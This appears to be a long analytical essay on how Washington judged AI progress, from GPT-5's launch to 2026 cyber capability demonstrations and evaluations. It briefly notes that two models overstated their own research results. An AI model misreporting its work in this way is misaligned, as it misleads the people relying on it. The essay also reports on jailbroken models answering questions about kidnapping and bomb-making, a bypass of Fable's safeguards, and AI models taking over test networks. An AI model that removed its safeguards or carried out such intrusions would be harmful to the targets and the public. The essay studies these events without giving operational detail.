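In Senate testimony in 2023, Altman defended releasing AI models one after another by saying that people and institutions "need time to update and adjust". On that view, every release is also a demonstration to policymakers. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and although it was better than its predecessors, some people in Washington took it as a sign that AI progress had stalled. A week later, *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences*, published in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, argued that the release might have undone much of what policymakers had learned from earlier ones.

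### What Altman promised

Altman had been raising expectations for months. In late 2024 he said AGI might arrive in 2025, and in January he wrote, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI" (Goldman, 2025, *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*). In July he compared OpenAI's research to the Manhattan Project and said he felt "useless" beside its newest model. The day before the launch he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars* (Vandenbroeck, *The Cost of the AGI Delusion*). He also promised that even free users would get the equivalent of PhD-level intelligence (Axios, 2025).

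That last comparison invited people to judge GPT-5 as they would judge a person with a doctorate, who can reliably spell and count. The name raised expectations too. OpenAI had released only one notable model, GPT-3.5, between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so GPT-4 looked like a great leap. After GPT-4 it released several, including the reasoning models o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering. Users had already seen much of the improvement by the time GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 was also not a much bigger model, and Transformer suggested that OpenAI might have avoided the confusion by giving the name GPT-5 to o3.

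### The faulty charts and the broken router

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in a livestream with bar charts that did not match their labels. On a chart of programming scores, a bar marked 69.1% was the same height as one marked 30.8%, and a bar marked 52.8% was taller than both, as FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out. The chart therefore made GPT-5's score without extended reasoning (52.8%) look higher than o3's (69.1%). With reasoning, GPT-5 scored 74.9%.

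In another chart, about deception, GPT-5's bar was marked 50.0 but was shorter than one marked 47.4. Here the label was wrong and made GPT-5 look worse than it was, since OpenAI's written announcement put its rate at 16.5%. Altman called the episode a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its blog post, according to Futurism's *Off the Charts*. He blamed mistakes by tired staff who had been working late, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. The charts were evidence of careless preparation, but not of what the model could do.

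A fault in ChatGPT did more to mislead people. GPT-5 was a set of models, and a program called a router sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasoned at length. The router broke down for part of the launch period, and Altman admitted that this had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent. Many people who thought they were testing OpenAI's best model were therefore testing a weaker one.

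OpenAI had also withdrawn older models, including GPT-4o, whose friendlier manner many users missed. It brought GPT-4o back within days. At a dinner with reporters the following week, Altman said, "I think we totally screwed up some things on the rollout," according to Fortune (2025), which cited The Verge. Platformer, whose reporter was there, reported the same admission in slightly different words. People who wanted GPT-4o back were mostly complaining about GPT-5's personality, which is a poor guide to its ability.

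### What David Sacks wrote

On 9 August, two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." He wrote that doomers, people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe, had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". Instead, he said, the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were developing different strengths.

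Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the whole post, which is mostly about competition. Sacks welcomed the rivalry among five American companies because he feared a monopoly allied with the state more than runaway AI. He thought open models could provide 80% to 90% of the capability at 10% to 20% of the cost, and that specialised applications would capture much of AI's value. He also thought people still had to set the goals, supply the context and check the output, so he called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself".

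Sacks never named GPT-5 in the post, referring instead to "the latest releases", and he acknowledged "strong improvement". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* noted his caveat that the situation "could change". A reader could also agree with him without being disappointed in GPT-5. The blogger who reproduced his post was "quite pleased" with the model.

His evidence was good against the claim that one company had already pulled away, but weaker against the claim that one might later. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others published that April, described AI taking over AI research in 2027, so a close race in 2025 did not contradict it. Similar scores also don't show how fast companies are improving, because several can improve quickly and stay level.

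His claim about jobs was disputed from the start. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, cited a survey that found a 140% jump in layoffs in July, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". But this was weak evidence against him, because employers may prefer to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway.

### What Sriram Krishnan wrote

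Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made a stronger claim, writing on X that "this notion of imminent AGI" had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He posted this after the launch and no later than 9 September, when Zvi (2025) responded to it in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*.

Whether Krishnan was right depends on what "imminent" means. Altman had suggested AGI might come in 2025, and Elon Musk had said 2025 or 2026. GPT-5 was fair evidence against such early forecasts, since the best-known AI company had released its most anticipated model and almost nobody thought it was AGI. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI closely and expects it to be dangerous, accepted that Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or a year. But many of the people Krishnan was criticising meant within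 several years, and one product was not enough to disprove that. Even Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of language models who considered GPT-5 a failure, expected AGI in roughly 8 to 15 years.

Others in the administration shared Krishnan's view. Transformer's *AI's child safety failures are becoming unignorable* quotes Dean Ball, who had just left his job as a White House adviser, as saying that most people there thought an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, was "overblown and unlikely to happen". But Ball wrote that people who inferred a slowdown from GPT-5 were "fooling themselves", and that models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

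Zvi's *GPT-5* also quotes Dave Kasten, who works on AI policy in Washington. Kasten said "tons of people who barely use AI" had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. This is one man's impression, but it suggests the belief spread mostly among people who had not tested the model themselves.

### What METR measured

The evaluation group METR had measured GPT-5 before its release. METR gives AI agents more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then finds the task length at which an agent would succeed half the time, which it calls the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. OpenAI's o3, released less than four months earlier, had a horizon of about 1 hour and 32 minutes.

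That rise is equivalent to a doubling about every six and a half months. METR had found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, so GPT-5 was on trend. (METR later recalculated its figures with more tasks, which is probably why Understanding AI gives about 3 hours for GPT-5.)

The same method helps explain why so many users noticed little change. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. It can be written as

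p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. METR estimated that GPT-5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.81. The table applies that value to all three models, although each really has its own, and uses the horizon of about 4 minutes that METR found for GPT-4.

| Time a person would need | GPT-4 | o3 | GPT-5 |
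|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 76% | 98% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 45% | 53% |
| 8 hours | 2% | 21% | 26% |

On one-minute tasks, the success rates of o3 and GPT-5 differ by less than one percentage point, which nobody would notice in conversation. At two hours the gap is 8 points, and GPT-4 hardly ever succeeds. These are software tasks, but the reasoning also applies to chat. Most people ask a chatbot for things like a recipe or a short email, which earlier models already handled well, so a better model can improve only a little on their answers. Altman made a similar distinction when he said that chatbots were "not going to get much better" while the underlying models were improving rapidly.

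The table also supports those who called GPT-5 incremental, because it shows a modest improvement over o3. But they were mistaken if they took that improvement to be all the progress since GPT-4.

METR's horizon of about two hours does not mean that GPT-5 could do any two-hour job. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks were also tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

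Results in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) support Sacks's point about checking. In a randomised trial, experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025, though they believed the tools had made them faster. When METR gave an AI agent some of the same jobs, the agent's code often passed the automatic tests but very rarely passed a human review. Yet the report also says that AI's ability to work alone on software may recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend. An official could have used these results to argue that AI was less useful than its scores implied, but not that it had stopped improving.

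### Miscounted letters

The failures that spread online after the launch were short, funny and easy to check. Users shared US maps on which ChatGPT had mislabelled the states. The sociologist Kieran Healy posted a conversation in which GPT-5 kept counting three b's in "blueberry".

Letter counting is hard for language models because software cuts the text into chunks, often whole words or large parts of them, and replaces each chunk with a number. Since the model receives numbers rather than letters, it has to have learned which letters each chunk contains. It can avoid the problem by spelling the word out first or by writing a short program to count, but a fast model that answers immediately may do neither.

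The blueberry answer was a real error, and it was good evidence that GPT-5 did not resemble a person with a doctorate in every respect. But it provided almost no evidence about GPT-5's ability in programming or mathematics. In the week after the launch, while people were still sharing such mistakes, news came that an OpenAI system had scored high enough for a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. The public could not use that system in ChatGPT.

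Gary Marcus wrote in The New York Times that GPT-5 "couldn't count reliably". Zvi Mowshowitz replied that of course it could, and that critics had built their examples to trip it up. Neither gave a success rate, and one conversation about blueberries can't show how often GPT-5 counts correctly.

### Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking"

Two months before the launch, researchers at Apple published a more serious argument that AI models' abilities were limited. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, some of whom had run the kiwi experiment, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers could make each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and a program checked every move.

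On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. Marcus asked whether the paper was "a knockout blow" for language models.

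The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote it with Anthropic's Claude and listed the model as an author. He later said the paper contained errors, but two of its objections deserve attention.

The first is about length. A tower of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or chunks of text. At about ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disk solution would take more than 300,000 tokens, so the models were certain to fail. But a ten-disk solution takes only about 10,000 tokens, and the models failed there too, so the limit explains only their failures on the largest puzzles.

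Lawsen's other objection is correct. In the river-crossing puzzle, several pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures.

Small errors also add up. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 97% of the time, but the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023, only 36% of the time. At 99% per move, it would almost never solve the ten-disk puzzle. Some of the sudden collapse may therefore reflect ordinary unreliability over a long series of moves, and most people would also make a mistake writing out 1,023 moves by hand. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the solution, they could write one.

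None of this explains the paper's most interesting result, which is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could almost always solve a five-disk tower in 31 moves but failed a river crossing with three pairs that can be solved in 11. The researchers suggested that the model had seen few river crossings of that size in training. The result is strong evidence of uneven skill, but the experiment could not show that the models' reasoning was an illusion, because it tested four puzzles without letting the models run code. In July, a month after the paper appeared, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language.

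### Did the launch change policy?

Analysts told the Financial Times that Washington no longer considered AGI a risk and had switched its focus to making American chips and models dominant. Zvi objected that the White House had chosen this course before GPT-5 came out, and the dates support him.

President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI safety testing on his first day back in office, in January 2025. By July, Nvidia was preparing to sell its H20 AI chips to China again, Zvi reports in *AI #125*. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, the White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July, fifteen days before the GPT-5 launch. By then the Senate had also voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a large budget bill, Zvi reports in *AI #123*.

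Trump did make one important decision within days of the launch, agreeing to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. But the White House's technology staff had reportedly not vetted the deal, so it is unlikely to have come from a reassessment of AGI. The administration's aim also stayed the same. Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reported that in September Krishnan defined the "race" with China as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications.

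The launch gave officials a new argument for a policy they already had. It may also have made preparing for more powerful AI seem less urgent, as Transformer feared, but no measure is known to have been dropped because of it. Disappointment did not always favour less regulation. *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, an opinion piece in Bloomberg Government, treated the launch as a sign that executives might be misleading investors and called on Congress to act.

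### How the belief fared

Later results soon undercut the belief that progress had stalled. In November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a wide range of 75 to 350 minutes, and called the result on trend. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its list and warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. By late 2026, models had solved famous open problems in mathematics. When AGI will arrive, or whether an existing system already qualifies, still depends on the definition, but nobody could reasonably claim that the GPT-5 launch had proved AGI was distant.

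Other parts of Sacks's argument have held up better. In late 2026 the two highest-ranked models on Epoch's capability index came from different companies, so no single developer was far ahead of the rest. People also still had to check what models produced, and Epoch found that two models had overstated their own research results. Sacks has been right so far that one company would not dominate, but the number of leading companies was never good evidence of how fast AI was improving.

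The White House changed course in spring 2026 because of Mythos's hacking ability, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, but Krishnan and Sacks continued to oppose formal licensing. In July Krishnan, who was leaving his post, said, "There will not be an FDA for AI," referring to the agency that approves medicines (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*). In August Sacks accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that license American drivers (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). By then neither man could still cite a stall in progress, so their opposition to licensing probably never depended much on GPT-5.

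## Live hacking demonstrations for the United States Congress in 2026

About nine months after the GPT-5 launch convinced some people in Washington that AI progress had stalled, members of the House of Representatives watched two demonstrations that frightened several of them. On 22 April 2026, government researchers showed them AI models without safeguards. On 13 May, Anthropic showed the House Homeland Security Committee Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had kept from the public because of its hacking ability. Both sessions were closed, so the public knows about them mainly from attendees' later accounts. In those accounts, what the model did at the May session ranges from finding software flaws to emptying bank accounts.

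### Models without safeguards

Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI train their public models to refuse requests for help with violence and other crimes. A counterterrorism research centre of the Department of Homeland Security ran the April briefing for all House members on models with these safeguards removed. Members could put their own questions to the models. *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI* (Nickel, 2026) reported that the models came from the United States and abroad and that the researchers concealed the models' names.

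Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, asked one model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, called what he had seen "very scary". Committee members said the session made regulating AI feel more urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*.

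This was a better demonstration than most. The members typed questions themselves, so the presenters could not have shown only the ones that worked. The centre's research also compared an unprotected model with a protected one, which refused the same request. And a single answer was enough to prove the main point, that some models will respond to requests of this kind.

The session could not show how much the answers would help a criminal. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said that the models "gave answers" when asked how to make a nuclear bomb, but few members of Congress could tell whether a fluent answer would work. Neither Politico nor Axios reported that anyone had checked the answers or compared them with what a person could find through a search engine.

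Pfluger concluded that "guardrails need to be attached", but the models he saw had once had guardrails, which someone had removed. A law requiring developers to add safeguards would therefore not be enough. Legislators would also have to consider how easily people can remove safeguards and who can get the models. Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, came closer to this problem when he said that most of the tools were easy to obtain.

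### What Anthropic showed on 13 May

Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It gave the model to a limited group of companies and other organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, presented it to the committee with a colleague, Josh Tilstra, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*. Some of the members with the most responsibility for the subject were absent, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee, Ogles and the Democrat Delia Ramirez. Ramirez's staff were to brief her.

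The committee aide who first described the demonstration to reporters said that members had seen how advanced AI can "identify and reason through software vulnerabilities", and that this made it urgent for federal agencies to get such models and repair their systems. Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* reported that members also asked about keeping advanced chips from China and about which agencies could use Mythos. CISA, which helps protect civilian government networks, reportedly did not have full access.

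Two members described something more dramatic. Lou Correa, a California Democrat, told Politico after the briefing that the tool had easily broken into his bank account. Miller and Mak (2026), in *What to know about the AI models that are jolting Washington*, paraphrased him and gave no further details. In late June, Garbarino said at an event run by Punchbowl News, a Washington news outlet, that Anthropic had told the model to "find a vulnerability in a bank and empty accounts". He said the model "then went and did it" and could also find and repair the flaw.

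The House Homeland Security Committee published Garbarino's remarks in the release *We Need to Be Able to Defend At Computer Speed* (2026). There, the committee described the demonstration much as its aide had, as showing how AI can find software vulnerabilities. Its own description did not mention a bank.

The story changed as other outlets picked it up. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after ‘closed-door demo’ of new tech* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also demonstrated "far more nefarious uses" of Mythos, citing a plan to kidnap a lawmaker. Punchbowl had attributed the plan only to "one unspecified model". The plan was almost certainly the answer Garbarino had described in April, when Department of Homeland Security researchers were presenting models without safeguards. The reported response time had also grown, from under three seconds to 30 seconds. Anyone who read only this version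 would have thought that Anthropic's model planned kidnappings on request.

### Was it a real bank?

The public record, including Politico's article and the published versions of Garbarino's remarks, does not show whether the bank was real or simulated. The committee's transcript has cuts just before and after the passage about the bank, so editing may have removed a qualification.

Anthropic could have set up the demonstration in at least three ways. It may have built a practice bank with invented accounts, perhaps including one in Correa's name, run real banking software on an isolated computer, or attacked a working bank with that bank's permission. A practice bank is the most likely, since taking a customer's money in front of a congressional committee would be extremely risky, but this is a guess based on what a careful company would do.

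Members could learn much less from a practice bank. If the presenters had planted the flaw, the demonstration would have shown only that Mythos could find a planted weakness. If the practice bank ran genuine software, it would have been harder to break into, but Mythos would still not have had to get past a bank's security staff or its checks for unusual payments. Garbarino's account could be accurate even if the bank was a mock-up, but most people who heard it would have thought of their own bank.

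No one said how many times Anthropic had rehearsed the attack or how often it had failed. The members saw Mythos succeed in conditions they could not describe afterwards, so they had almost no basis for estimating how often it would succeed elsewhere. A short written statement from the presenter could have provided most of this information.

### What British testers measured

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, had already tested Mythos Preview on tasks with stated conditions and repeated attempts. In one set, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level tasks in this set before April 2025. The institute's paper *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on those tasks.

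These tasks test separate skills, but a real attacker has to combine many steps across several computers. The institute therefore also used a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attack and defence. Its range, called The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

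Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65% could plausibly have produced this result.

If the true success rate were 30%, a presenter who tried The Last Ones once in front of a committee would have a 70% chance of failing, and a failure might reassure the members. An attacker who could try ten times would have a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7¹⁰), if the attempts were independent. Even a modest success rate is therefore dangerous when failure has no consequences for the attacker. On a monitored network, though, each failed attempt might alert the defenders.

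The institute's test range had no defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies use, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers had given the model access to the network and told it to attack. They concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but they could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. These results make it quite believable that Mythos could rob a poorly protected practice bank, but they do not show whether it could rob a real one.

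Mythos Preview failed on the institute's other range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. People could easily have concluded that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. But the failure was little evidence of that, because the model got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary computers.

In May the institute reported that a newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones, from 3 successes to 6, is small enough that it might be luck, but no model had finished Cooling Tower before. AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds that Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks in the institute's narrower test set, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. The test set was therefore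 nearly saturated and could no longer measure how much better the model was than its predecessors.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Garbarino's account combined two skills that Epoch AI has tried to separate. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software, such as a line of code that lets an intruder corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development means working out how to use a known weakness to do something unauthorised. An attacker needs both, and a model can improve at one much more than at the other.

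Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch attributed this to some testers using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and others relying on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

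The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like the effect of a much better model, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using it. If organisations suddenly search much harder, they will find more flaws even with an old tool. A startup called AISLE said that some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. (Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large body of code.)

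The most discouraging result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers had already searched the code with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. This was a demanding test, but it could not easily distinguish a good tool from an excellent one, because even a perfect tool will find almost nothing if almost no flaws are left. The result fits Epoch's view that earlier models were already very good at this work, but Mythos Preview might still do better than they would on code that fewer people had checked.

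Epoch concluded that the abilities of the Mythos models "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access to them would force organisations to repair flaws much faster. The nine security researchers and technology leaders whom Miller and Mak interviewed for Politico agreed. All had tried Mythos or GPT-5.5, and all said such tools were advancing much faster than expected. Several worked for companies that sell security products, so they had some commercial interest in raising alarm. But Isaac Evans, who heads one such company, gave a more measured assessment that matched Epoch's. He said Mythos was not superhuman in every respect but had an "uncanny ability" to write exploits in some narrow cases.

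Members of Congress were therefore right to think that something important had changed. The best-supported part of the bank story is that Mythos could turn a flaw into a working attack. There was weaker evidence that it could find flaws that all earlier models would have missed, and nobody had measured how likely it was to succeed against a bank that was defending itself.

### The warning to banks and the executive order

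The government's response began before either demonstration. By 10 April, three days after Anthropic's announcement, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury had summoned the heads of the largest American banks to warn them about Mythos. *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) reports that the Fed had no access to the model for at least three months after that, so it must have based its warning on what Anthropic and others said. A week after the warning, Fortune's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (2026) reported that the concern had reached the top of the administration.

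The banks had good reason to act on the company's word as a precaution, because repairing software does little harm even if the warning turns out to be exaggerated. Some institutions used the following months to make repairs. A lasting restriction would have been harder to justify on the same evidence.

The White House was also moving towards checking models before their release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May, eight days before Anthropic's demonstration to the committee, that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models. Axios named Mythos as the first model to cause panic and added that GPT-5.5 now matched it. Epoch's later analysis suggests that GPT-5.5 matched only the early version of Mythos Preview, but officials had good reason to expect other companies to catch up soon.

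In June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary framework for the government to review AI models, Politico (2026) reported. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) explains that the order called for government access to models up to 30 days before release and expressly imposed no licensing requirement.

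The May demonstration probably came too late to determine this policy, though it may have helped win support for the order in Congress. Garbarino said he was very happy with the order and the role it gave CISA. The April demonstration came early enough that it could have influenced the policy, but it was about a different danger. A voluntary review of the leading companies' new models would do little about the models the members saw in April, which had no safeguards and were easy to obtain.

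### The June export restrictions

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its new Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards against hacking. On 12 June the government put export controls on both models. Under American rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology counts as an export, even inside the United States or if the person works for the company. According to Fortune (2026), the controls forced Anthropic to disable both models for all users.

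Reports differ on what prompted the decision. In the most detailed account, researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy called Bessent the same day and stressed that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Anthropic agreed that Amazon's alert seemed to have triggered the ban but disputed how serious the finding was, according to an article reproduced by Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. Raw Story instead attributed the restrictions to what Mythos could do.

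These explanations are compatible. A way around Fable's safeguards was alarming only because the underlying model was so good at hacking. Amazon's finding also can't fully explain why the government restricted Mythos 5, which did not have those extra safeguards. The government's underlying worry was probably the model's hacking ability, and Amazon's call probably prompted it to act that week.

But ability alone would not explain why the government treated the two companies differently. On 22 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, OpenAI released an update to its own hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reported that the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5. However, Epoch suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, and a gap of 1.8 percentage points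 on its 1,507 flaws could easily be chance. Still, nobody in the government publicly explained why only OpenAI's release could go ahead.

None of these accounts mentions the demonstrations to Congress as a factor in the decision. Four House members, two from each party, had to write to the Commerce Secretary for information about it. One was Ted Lieu, who had hosted Altman's dinner in 2023. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

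### What the demonstrations changed in Congress

The demonstrations had a clearer effect on what members said. In late June Garbarino used the bank story to argue that federal agencies needed models like Mythos, because they could not keep defending at "human speed" against attackers working at computer speed. He wanted guardrails and a government role in testing, but he opposed slowing AI down. He also backed a federal AI framework proposed by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat.

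Garbarino was interested in the subject before the May demonstration, which gave him a vivid example for arguments he was already inclined to make. His committee had heard testimony from Graham in December 2025, and Axios reported in April that Garbarino was holding private meetings with AI executives and discussing a federal framework with Obernolte.

The demonstration also served Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it resisted some military uses of its models, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. Showing the model attack a bank and then repair the flaw suggested that the government needed Anthropic's product to protect itself. The independent tests partly support that conclusion, but Anthropic chose the task and stood to gain from it.

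Garbarino admitted that he had learned little from the demonstration about what to do. "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is," he said, as quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026). He also estimated that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was happening in AI. In June, his subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing with witnesses from Google, an industry body, a security startup and a civil liberties group, so members at least heard from people other than Mythos's developer.

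### The harder test in December

The AI Security Institute's April caveats were accurate, but some soon became outdated. The institute built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports results on the hardest, Zero Energy. This range has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a way in.

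| Reported in | Model | Range | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 attempts |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
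| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 runs |

All twelve runs succeeded, which makes a true success rate below about 78% unlikely and is much stronger evidence of reliability than the April result. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer".

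The headlines still involved some selection, since five hours was the time of the fastest run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that this run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. The institute's median cost for the model was $168, which is still very little for taking over a company's network, so choosing the fastest run made the result more striking without changing what it meant.

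In its April caveats, the institute said that it did not know how Mythos Preview would do against better defences and that later models would be more capable. It did not claim that only badly protected networks were at risk, and anyone who read the caveats that way would have been wrong within eight months.

Other caveats still applied in December. Nobody defended Zero Energy while the models attacked it, although the institute had announced in the spring that it would add active defences to its tests. The models began with access to the network, and a mistake in the setup gave them more access than the testers intended. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public models.

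That last condition matters most for ordinary users, who would find it harder to repeat the attack. It is less reassuring when people find a way around the safeguards, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable in June, or obtain a model without them. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

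The absence of defenders could matter even more because the models' hacking skills were uneven. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, compares the model with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, but success at evasion, which involves avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%. GPT-6 Astra did not successfully attack any of Irregular's fully hardened targets. Zero Energy did not test whether the models could escape the notice of a security team like the one a real bank has.

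## Experiments on how people generalise from one AI performance

There is no record of anyone asking the members of Congress who watched Mythos attack a bank how well they expected it to do at other tasks, so we don't know how accurate their expectations were. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have measured the accuracy of such expectations in experiments. They showed people how an AI did on one question, asked how it would do on another, and compared the predictions with the AI's real performance. Nearly all the participants were members of the public paid to take part online. They tended to expect an AI's skills to be related in the way a person's are, and in one experiment even more closely.

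### How far one success should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the right size of the change. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has skill B, and then sees it use skill A. Skill A might be passing the bar exam, for instance, and skill B checking that the cases cited in a legal brief exist. The new probability of B is

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / [P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)].

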